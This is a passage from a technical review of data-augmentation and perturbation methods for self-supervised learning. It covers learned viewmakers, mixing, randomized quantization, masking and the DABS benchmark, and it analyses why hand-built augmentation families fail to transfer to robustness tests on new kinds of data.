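The expert set had an advantage because it includes blur, brightness and contrast changes, which are also in the test. The 2.7-point gain from adding the viewmaker to the expert set is therefore more informative than the viewmaker's lower score when used alone. Most of this gain came on noise and frosted-glass blur, which disturb individual pixels as the viewmaker does, so the viewmaker may protect mainly against damage that resembles its own.

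### Later versions

The usual viewmaker has to train against the encoder. Bayrooti and colleagues removed this requirement with Divmaker, which learns to produce two copies that resemble the original but differ from each other. Divmaker scored 95.7% on their 13-band satellite images, slightly below the viewmaker, and 71.7% on ordinary colour satellite photographs, above the viewmaker but below the expert set.

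Moving the method to a new kind of data can still take expert work. In *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction*, Chayapathy, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when the hot gas in a fusion reactor becomes unstable. They split each recording into a slow trend and faster variation, and built a new kind of generator for each part. The average gains over training without augmentation were small. The three prediction models improved by 0.001, 0.016 and 0.008 on a standard measure of how well a model separates dangerous runs from safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

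The most relevant test for robustness used a reactor absent from the training data. On that reactor, this measure rose for two models and fell for the third. A second score, which penalises missed disruptions more than false alarms, fell for all three, in one case from 0.499 to 0.342. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Perturbations that destroy the label

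A perturbation can help training because it sometimes removes the information that identifies the right answer. *Feature Dropout* shows this with inputs that contain two things to recognise. Three of its four datasets overlay CIFAR-10 photographs with a shape, copies of a digit or copies of a letter. In the fourth, a spoken digit is mixed with café, machine or traffic noise.

In such data, an encoder can use one feature as a shortcut. If a photograph has four copies of the digit 7 on it, the encoder can match its two perturbed versions by detecting the 7s, and learn little about the photograph. The viewmaker learned to scribble over the digits in some versions, which forced the encoder to use the photograph too.

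| Data | Main content: expert | Main content: viewmaker | Added content: expert | Added content: viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with shapes | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with digits | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| Photographs with letters | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Spoken digits with background noise | 53.6% | 60.8% | 47.2% | 97.0% |

A further experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers stopped the viewmaker from changing the overlaid shapes, accuracy on the photographs fell from 79.8% to 26.0%. With overlaid letters instead of shapes, it fell from 71.9% to 23.2%. They also proved that, under certain conditions, adding noise to one feature helps a simple linear model learn the others faster.

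Hand-built augmentations can also change an input so much that its label no longer applies. Any photograph turns white if it is brightened enough times, so a network completely invariant to brightening would have to give the same output for every photograph.

Copies that obscure the labelled object, like crops that miss it, do little harm in training but count as errors in a test. Suppose a viewmaker makes 100 versions of a picture of a 7 and obscures the digit in 40 of them. A model that reads all the legible ones correctly might score only 60%. The distortion budget is no help in finding the 40 illegible versions, because every version has the same total change before any values are cut off.

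*Feature Dropout* found roughly this split. The researchers perturbed single examples 1,200 times each and had a classifier pretrained with expert augmentations identify the overlaid object. Its confidence in the right answer tended to be high or low, with less in between. A classifier built on the encoder that had trained with the viewmaker showed no such split and did well throughout, so some of the "destroyed" information was still available to a network trained on these changes. Another network's success is therefore not enough to show that a label has survived for people, and a test still needs human checks like those used for diffusion images.

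### Mixing two inputs

Simpler methods do without a second network. Lee and colleagues mix two inputs from the same batch:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

In contrastive pretraining, every input in a batch counts as its own class, so with λ = 0.7 the encoder has to match the mixture to the first input with weight 0.7 and to the second with weight 0.3. The table shows the effect on accuracy with and without other augmentations.

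| Data | No augmentation | Mixing only | Other augmentations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 83.4% | 93.5% | 96.1% |
| Spoken commands | 76.9% | 92.8% | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| Forest types, from a table of measurements | 69.6% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 73.1% |
| Particle collisions, from a table with a million rows | 65.5% | 72.9% | 74.9% | 74.5% |

Mixing helps most where no good augmentations exist. For forest types, adding random masking, the only other operation used on tables, brought no further gain. The mixing-only figure for CIFAR-10 includes a second step that blends in two more images without changing the target. Without that step, the figure was 75.1%.

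Mixing helps less as the dataset grows. It raised accuracy by 2.9 points on 100 ImageNet classes but only 0.4 on all 1,000, and slightly lowered accuracy on the million collisions. Lee and colleagues warn that a variant that pastes part of one input into another makes no sense if neighbouring values are unrelated, as they often are in a table.

### Removing precision or hiding parts

*Randomized Quantization* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2022) perturbs data by making its values less precise. For each channel, such as red in a photograph, it randomly divides the range of values into bins, then replaces every value in a bin with the same random value from that bin. Suppose four pixels have values of 0.12, 0.18, 0.55 and 0.90, and the bins meet at 0.3 and 0.7. The result might be 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.80. The first two pixels are now identical, but the larger differences remain.

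On ImageNet, pretraining with random crops alone gave 50.0%. Combining random crops with i-Mix gave 55.4%, with colour changes 60.1%, and with randomized quantization 67.9%. The full hand-built set reached 68.9%. Quantization without random crops gave only 42.9%, so the 67.9% result still relies on an operation designed for images.

In *masked pretraining*, a network is given part of an input and predicts the rest, instead of matching two perturbed copies. Jang, Tack and colleagues (2023) extended this method and tested it on many kinds of data in *Modality-Agnostic Self-Supervised Learning with Meta-Learned Masked Auto-Encoder*. Their version improved on the accuracy of earlier generic methods, from 53.6% to 69.4% on DNA sequences and from 60.2% to 79.8% on identifying speakers in LibriSpeech.

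Masking also involves assumptions about the data. If a program hides scattered pixels, a network can fill them in from their neighbours without recognising anything, so image researchers hide whole patches, and text researchers hide whole words. In *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoders for Domain-Agnostic Self-Supervised Learning*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore count a method as generic only if rearranging the values of every input in the same way doesn't affect what the network learns. By this standard, a viewmaker isn't fully generic, because Tamkin and colleagues built it from an image-processing network and turned the speech and sensor readings into spectrograms so that it could process them.

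Xie and colleagues choose masks using the network's *attention*, which indicates the parts of an input it uses together. After pretraining on proteins with these masks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability was 0.80, compared with 0.76 with random masks, 0.76 for a specialised protein model and 0.66 without pretraining. On two other protein tasks, learned masks were only 0.01 better than random ones, so random masking provided most of the benefit.

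Recent work often returns to adapting the perturbation to the data. *Structured-Noise Masked Modeling for Video, Audio and Beyond* (2025) replaces purely random masks with patterns that suit the structure of video and sound, and reports consistent improvements. *Discrepancy-Aware Contrastive Adaptation in Medical Time Series Analysis* (2025) learns different internal versions of a medical recording, which reduces the need to design pairs by hand. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) requires a perturbation to preserve the label, keep enough information to identify that label, and produce copies that differ enough. It argues that common time-series operations, such as jitter, scaling and masking, often fail at least one of these conditions.

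### One method on seven kinds of data

*DABS* (Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for measuring how generic such methods are. A method must use the same main network and pretraining task on seven kinds of data, without augmentations designed for any of them. Only the first step may differ, in which a small module turns an image patch, a word or a stretch of signal into an *embedding*, a list of numbers.

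"DABS: A Domain-Agnostic Benchmark for Self-Supervised Learning" introduced two methods that change an input's embeddings instead of the raw input, so they work on words as well as pixels. e-Mix blends the embeddings of two inputs, as i-Mix does with pixels. ShED shuffles 15% of an input's embeddings and trains the network to detect which ones moved.

The table gives average scores for each kind of data. Most are accuracies, but the X-ray scores measure how well a model separates sick from healthy patients, and some text scores are correlations.

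| Data | No pretraining | e-Mix | ShED | Randomized quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.9 | 25.6 | 17.9 | See below |
| English text | 42.3 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 44.7 |
| Text in seven languages | 58.1 | 59.9 | 56.2 | Not tested |
| Speech | 24.9 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 44.5 |
| Wearable sensors | 69.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 68.1 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| Images with captions | 51.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 | See below |

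Wu and colleagues used an earlier version of the benchmark with different scores for photographs and captioned images. In that version, quantization scored 32.1 on photographs, compared with 27.9 for e-Mix. On captioned images, quantization scored 54.5, below the 57.5 for a network without pretraining.

No method was best on everything. ShED, which came from a method for text, did best on English but was worse than no pretraining on text in seven languages. It also lost to e-Mix, which came from image research, on photographs. On the wearable-sensor dataset, Jang and colleagues later reported an improvement from 85.3% to 89.3% over the best earlier method, but ShED had already reached 88.7% in the table above, which makes the gain look smaller.

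### Using generic perturbations as tests

Almost all of these results measure accuracy on unperturbed data after pretraining, so they don't show whether the perturbations would make good tests. The table compares the methods on the properties an evaluator would need.

| Method | What sets the severity | What a person can inspect | Use on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewmaker | Average change per value | An irregular pattern that differs for every input | Not directly |
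| Mixing inputs | Share of the second input | Two inputs on top of each other | Only on embeddings |
| Randomized quantization | Number of bins | Fewer shades or sound levels | Only on embeddings |
| Masking | Share hidden | Exactly which parts are missing | Directly |
| Shuffling embeddings | Share moved | No readable or visible input | Directly, but inside the model |

As with hand-built operations, the same severity setting can represent different amounts of change on different kinds of data. A viewmaker's ε of 0.05 is a twentieth of the full brightness range for CIFAR-10 images, but a twentieth of a standard deviation for speech and sensor data. The best ε was 0.05 for images and 0.5 for wearable sensors, while 2.0 reduced sensor accuracy to 9.1%, about chance level for twelve activities. Similarly, Wu and colleagues used eight bins for photographs and five for sound, but thirty for 3D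 shapes because coarser bins damaged the shapes too much.

Another problem with mixing is that a half-and-half blend of a cat image and a dog image has no single right answer. Such blends can still help predict how well a network generalises, as they did in experiments by Schiff and colleagues.

A failure is also harder to act on if nobody can say what the perturbation changed. If a model fails on blurred photographs, an engineer can check the camera's focus or add blurred images to the training data. A viewmaker's pattern seldom suggests such a fix. Bayrooti and colleagues found that the patterns sometimes follow features in satellite images, but that their exact meaning is hard to determine. Masking is much easier to interpret, because an evaluator can see, for example, that the model fails when the left electrode is missing.

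The viewmaker's size limit doesn't work for text, because a language model receives each token as an ID number, and adding 0.05 to that number doesn't give a valid ID. An evaluator could apply the limit to embeddings instead, but the result usually doesn't match any token's embedding, so no user could type it. A small distance between embeddings also doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, because opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings. Embeddings also differ between models, so a change of the same size is a different test for each model.

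For images, an evaluator could still use a viewmaker to look for weaknesses. *Feature Dropout* suggests using it to show which features a network relies on, since it tends to alter those. If it repeatedly covers a hospital's logo on X-rays, the network may be using the logo to predict disease. The evaluator could then remove the logo from real X-rays and measure the effect. This test has a clear meaning, and removing the logo doesn't change the correct diagnosis.

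## Why hand-built families fail to transfer

An operation can fail on new data in two ways. It may change the correct answer, which makes the test invalid, or keep the answer but expose none of the weaknesses that matter in use.

Let y*(x) be the correct answer for input x, and π_θ(x) the same input after perturbation with severities θ. A family Θ gives a valid test if

$$y^*(\pi_\theta(x)) = y^*(x) \quad \text{for every test input } x \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta$$

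Where the answer includes a position, as in object detection, the right-hand side becomes the answer moved along with the image.

The condition also applies to combinations of operations. Rotating a 6 by 30 degrees leaves it a 6, but six such rotations turn it into a 9, so checking each operation on its own is not enough.

### Augmentation as symmetry

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, work out when perturbing training data should help. They consider a *group*, a set of reversible changes that also contains every combination of its members, such as all rotations. They assume that

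$$(gX \mid Y = y) =_d (X \mid Y = y)$$

where X is a random input, Y is its label, g is any change in the group, and =_d means "has the same distribution as". For mirroring, this says that a mirrored bird is still a bird and that mirrored bird pictures are exactly as common as the originals.

Their main result is that, under this assumption, averaging an estimate over the whole group leaves its bias unchanged and never increases its variance, so its mean squared error cannot rise. In one simulation, they estimated 100 values from noisy readings, knowing that the true values read the same forwards and backwards. Averaging the readings with their reversed copy halved the error.

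Real data is seldom exactly symmetric, and averaging then adds a bias. Suppose two readings have noise variance σ² and their true values differ by a gap of d. Using each reading alone gives an expected squared error of σ², and using their average for both gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

With σ² = 1 and d = 1, averaging lowers the error from 1 to 0.75. If σ² is 0.1 instead, averaging raises the error from 0.10 to 0.30. A slightly false symmetry can therefore help when data is scarce but hurt when it is plentiful.

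The theory doesn't cover every common operation. Chen and colleagues note that adding noise always changes the distribution of the data at least slightly. Masking isn't reversible, and rotations of up to 30 degrees don't form a group, because two in a row can add up to more than 30 degrees.

A valid test only requires that the perturbation keep the correct answer, while the theory also assumes that perturbed inputs are as likely as the originals. An upside-down car is still a car, even though photographs of one are rare. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) analyses a similar case, a linear regression in which the true relationship is symmetric but the inputs need not be. With 101 examples, 50 input variables, a symmetry that leaves 10 free parameters, and a noise variance of 1, ordinary regression has an expected error of 1.00 beyond the noise. Augmented training lowers this to 0.11. Applying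 the symmetry only at test time gives at least 0.20, and can give much more than 1.00 if the inputs are not symmetric. An evaluator should therefore ask both whether a perturbation keeps the answer and whether the model will ever encounter such inputs.

### Augmentation as removing information

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, start from information instead of symmetry. In contrastive pretraining, a network learns what two perturbed copies v₁ and v₂ of an input have in common. The best copies, they argue, share everything needed for the task and nothing else:

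$$\min I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

The *mutual information* I(a; b) is how much knowing a tells you about b. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes about 3.3 bits. Copies that share less than 3.3 bits of information about the digit make the task harder, and copies that share the background as well as the digit give the network something irrelevant to learn.

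They tested this with videos of a digit moving across a photograph, and controlled what the second copy had in common with the first.

| What the copies share | Digit error | Background error | Position error, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

Copies that shared all three were as useless for recognising digits as copies that shared only the background, because the network relied on the background. No single row is best for all three tasks, so the right perturbation depends on the task, even on the same data.

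The strength of a perturbation also matters. When Tian and colleagues used two patches of one photograph as the copies, accuracy rose and then fell as they moved the patches apart.

Removing irrelevant information may explain less of the benefit than this suggests. When pretraining DINOv2, Moutakanni and colleagues gave both copies of an image the same random colour changes and blur, so training did not push the network to ignore them. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1.3 points when they pretrained on ImageNet, and by 0.4 when they pretrained on 142 million images. They conclude that augmentation mainly acts as extra data. *Feature Dropout* also found that copies that destroy a label can help pretraining.

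Only the constraint in the formula matters for testing, and it is too weak. Suppose an evaluator mirrors every road sign. The pictures still contain all the information about the original labels, because anyone who knows they were mirrored can flip them back. But the correct answer for a mirrored "turn left" sign is "turn right", so a test that keeps the original labels is invalid.

### The new data lacks the symmetry

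An operation such as a flip assumes that the data has a particular property. If a missing symmetry causes the failure, the operation should fail on tasks where that assumption is false and work on others, even within one modality. Brain recordings fit this prediction well, since swapping the left and right electrodes is plausible for sleep but can reverse the correct answer for imagined hand movements. CIFAR-10-Corners also fits, because cropping its images no longer yields related parts.

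One result hints that flips and colour changes can help even where direction and colour matter, which would be evidence against this cause. When Moutakanni and colleagues removed flips, colour changes and blur from pretraining but kept crops with resizing, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 80.3% to 76.3%. Removing the resizing too raised it to 85.1%. If a missing symmetry were the problem, the first change should have raised accuracy, but the removed operations also supplied extra variety, which could explain the drop.

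### The data has no small steps

Pixel values are whole numbers too, usually from 0 to 255, but 120 and 121 look almost the same. Words have no such order.

Image operations based on small numerical changes should have no direct equivalent in text, and failures should appear abruptly. Paul and colleagues' work on code generation supports this, since their rewordings leave gaps that no further test can fill.

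Discrete data still allows valid tests. Renaming a variable consistently preserves a program's behaviour, though even a small edit to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Discreteness therefore limits how finely an evaluator can grade a change more than whether the change is valid. It would matter less as a cause of failed transfer if accuracy on text fell as smoothly with each added typo as accuracy on photographs falls with blur.

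### The new source has different faults

Blur imitates an out-of-focus camera, a fault that a thermometer cannot have. An operation borrowed from cameras may leave the correct answer unchanged and still be a poor test for another sensor, because it imitates damage that never occurs there. In that case, tests based on the new equipment's own faults should predict real failures better.

Speech recognition results support this, since Whisper coped well with background noise but badly with distant microphones at real gatherings. The problem also arises within images, where performance on synthetic fog poorly predicted performance on real fog. Mintun and colleagues suggest that results on synthetic corruptions should carry over to real damage that changes the image in a similar way, which could explain why researchers disagree about these corruptions.

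Other results show that borrowed operations can work. Plain noise harmed wind-power forecasts more than any other fault tested. In pretraining on speech, Tamkin and colleagues compared spectrogram masking with operations designed for sound, such as echo and changes of pitch and loudness. Accuracy on spoken digits was 63.9% with spectrogram masking and 31.7% with the sound operations. Accuracy after pretraining is only indirect evidence about robustness tests, but it shows that knowing the equipment doesn't guarantee a better set of operations.

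### Severity has no common unit

A severity level such as "level 3" is a label someone gave to a perturbation's setting. If transfer fails because the levels don't match across kinds of data, perturbations at the same level should damage some kinds more than others, and recalibrating the scale should fix the problem.

Masked pretraining offers a comparison because researchers report how much of the input is best to hide. The usual share is 75% for images and 90% for video. Even within sound, *Masked Modeling Duo* (2022) found that the best share varied, from 80% for environmental sounds to 70% for music and 60% for speech. A missing syllable is harder to fill in from the surrounding sound than a missing piece of a steady hum.

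The best share of the data to hide can differ even for the same recordings. *A cross-modal pre-training framework with video data for improving performance and generalization* (2025) uses fibre-optic cables as vibration sensors. Hiding 50% worked best when the data showed vibration by place and time, and 90% when the researchers also split it by frequency, which adds no new information. The error also rose unevenly as more was hidden, by 0.8 points from 90% to 95% and by another 10 from 95% to 98%.

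These are the best settings for training, not measures of a test's difficulty, and they don't always differ between kinds of data. *MAViL* (2022), which learns from sound and video together, found no significant benefit from separate values and uses 80% for both. But *Structured-Noise Masked Modeling for Video, Audio and Beyond* found 90% best for video and 80% best for sound.

One remedy is to choose severities that give a reference model the same error, as Mintun and colleagues did for their new corruptions, but the scale then depends on the reference model. Setting each level by the share of people who still answer correctly would be more meaningful, though more expensive. If large differences between modalities remained after such calibration, units could not be the main cause. Units also can't explain why flips fail, because a flip has no severity.

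### Why masking and noise transfer better

A flip keeps the answer only if direction is irrelevant, and a hue change makes sense only for data with colour channels. Masking and noise have a weaker condition: the evidence for the answer must be spread out enough to survive partial damage. Photographs, speech and most sensor series meet this condition if the damage is mild enough.

Noise and masking also imitate faults common to many devices. Cameras, microphones and thermometers all produce noise, and any of them can lose part of a signal. Masking works on text too, because hiding a word doesn't require a small numerical change. Noise is harder to carry over to text, since its counterpart, a typo, is a new operation with its own risks.

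Masking and noise both still fail where the evidence is concentrated in one place, such as a small tumour or the word "not". They don't always help in training either. Time masking hardly helped with sleep recordings, and when Tamkin and colleagues removed noise from the hand-built set for wearable sensors, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.6%. So the operations transfer, but each new kind of data needs its own limits on their strength.

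### Whether people have just tuned image operations longer

Researchers have refined image augmentations for many years and tuned network settings to suit them. Hand-built families might therefore look worse on sound or sensor data only because nobody has put in the same effort there.

Moutakanni and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They pretrained a network on ImageNet with resized crops as the only hand-designed operation. With settings tuned for larger datasets and longer training, it reached 49.6% accuracy. Adjusting only the learning rate to suit the smaller dataset raised this to 74.2%, and adjusting all the settings raised it to 78.7%. A researcher who had tried only the first settings would have greatly overestimated the need for the missing operations. With pretraining on 142 million images, accuracy was 84.4% with the full set of operations and 83.4% with plain crops.

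Reducing the set to plain crops also improved results on five of six satellite and chest X-ray datasets, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. This fits both explanations. The usual operations may rely on symmetries that X-rays lack, or researchers may have tuned them on other images.

CIFAR-10-Corners separates the two better because it changes only the images and keeps the operations and their history the same. On it, the expert set went from slightly ahead of the learned perturbations to clearly behind. More tuning might close that gap, but probably by weakening or dropping the crops, which would confirm that they didn't suit the data.

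Tuning probably explains a good part of the reported training gaps on speech and sensors, where the hand-built sets were often small or borrowed, but it can't explain invalid tests. A recording of "stop" played in reverse is no longer the word "stop", and tuning can't change that.

The most direct experiment would start with untuned operations for several modalities and give each modality the same number of tuning trials. If tuning effort explains the gaps between modalities, they should close as the number of trials grows. The table lists more specific experiments, each with equal tuning for both sides of the comparison.

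| Possible cause | Comparison | Result if the cause matters | Result if only tuning matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing symmetry | Flips on road signs with and without arrows | Flips fail only on signs with arrows | Flips work equally well on both |
| No small steps | The same sentences as speech and as text | Errors jump on text but rise smoothly on speech | Both curves have a similar shape |
| Different faults | Camera faults and faults from the new device's records | The device's faults predict real failures better | Both predict them equally well |
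| No common unit | Numbered levels and levels set by human accuracy | Calibration shrinks the differences between modalities | The differences remain until people tune the operations |

### What automation fixes and what it hides

A search that uses labels can discard an operation that assumes a false symmetry, as AutoAugment largely did with colour inversion on CIFAR-10. Without labels, the search lacks this check. Tian and colleagues trained a generator to recolour photographs so that the copies shared as little information as possible. When the photographs started in a format that separates brightness from colour, the generator lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. Adding 5,000 labelled images to its training raised accuracy to 87.0%.

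Searching a fixed list of faults can't find ones missing from the list, but a generator that learns from pairs of clean and damaged recordings, as in Wong and Kolter's work, could produce them if the pairs come from the right equipment.

The units of perturbation strength are not comparable across kinds of data. In training, searching for a suitable strength for each dataset removes much of this problem. In a search for failures, the fidelity measure has the same problem, because a similarity score of 0.9 does not necessarily allow as much damage to a text as to an image. Small changes to embeddings also only appear to solve the lack of small steps in text.

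Automatic validity checks can miss a changed label in the same way. For example, a validator that only checks whether an image looks like a digit will accept a 6 that has become a 9. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. The validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of the inputs no longer had the expected label.
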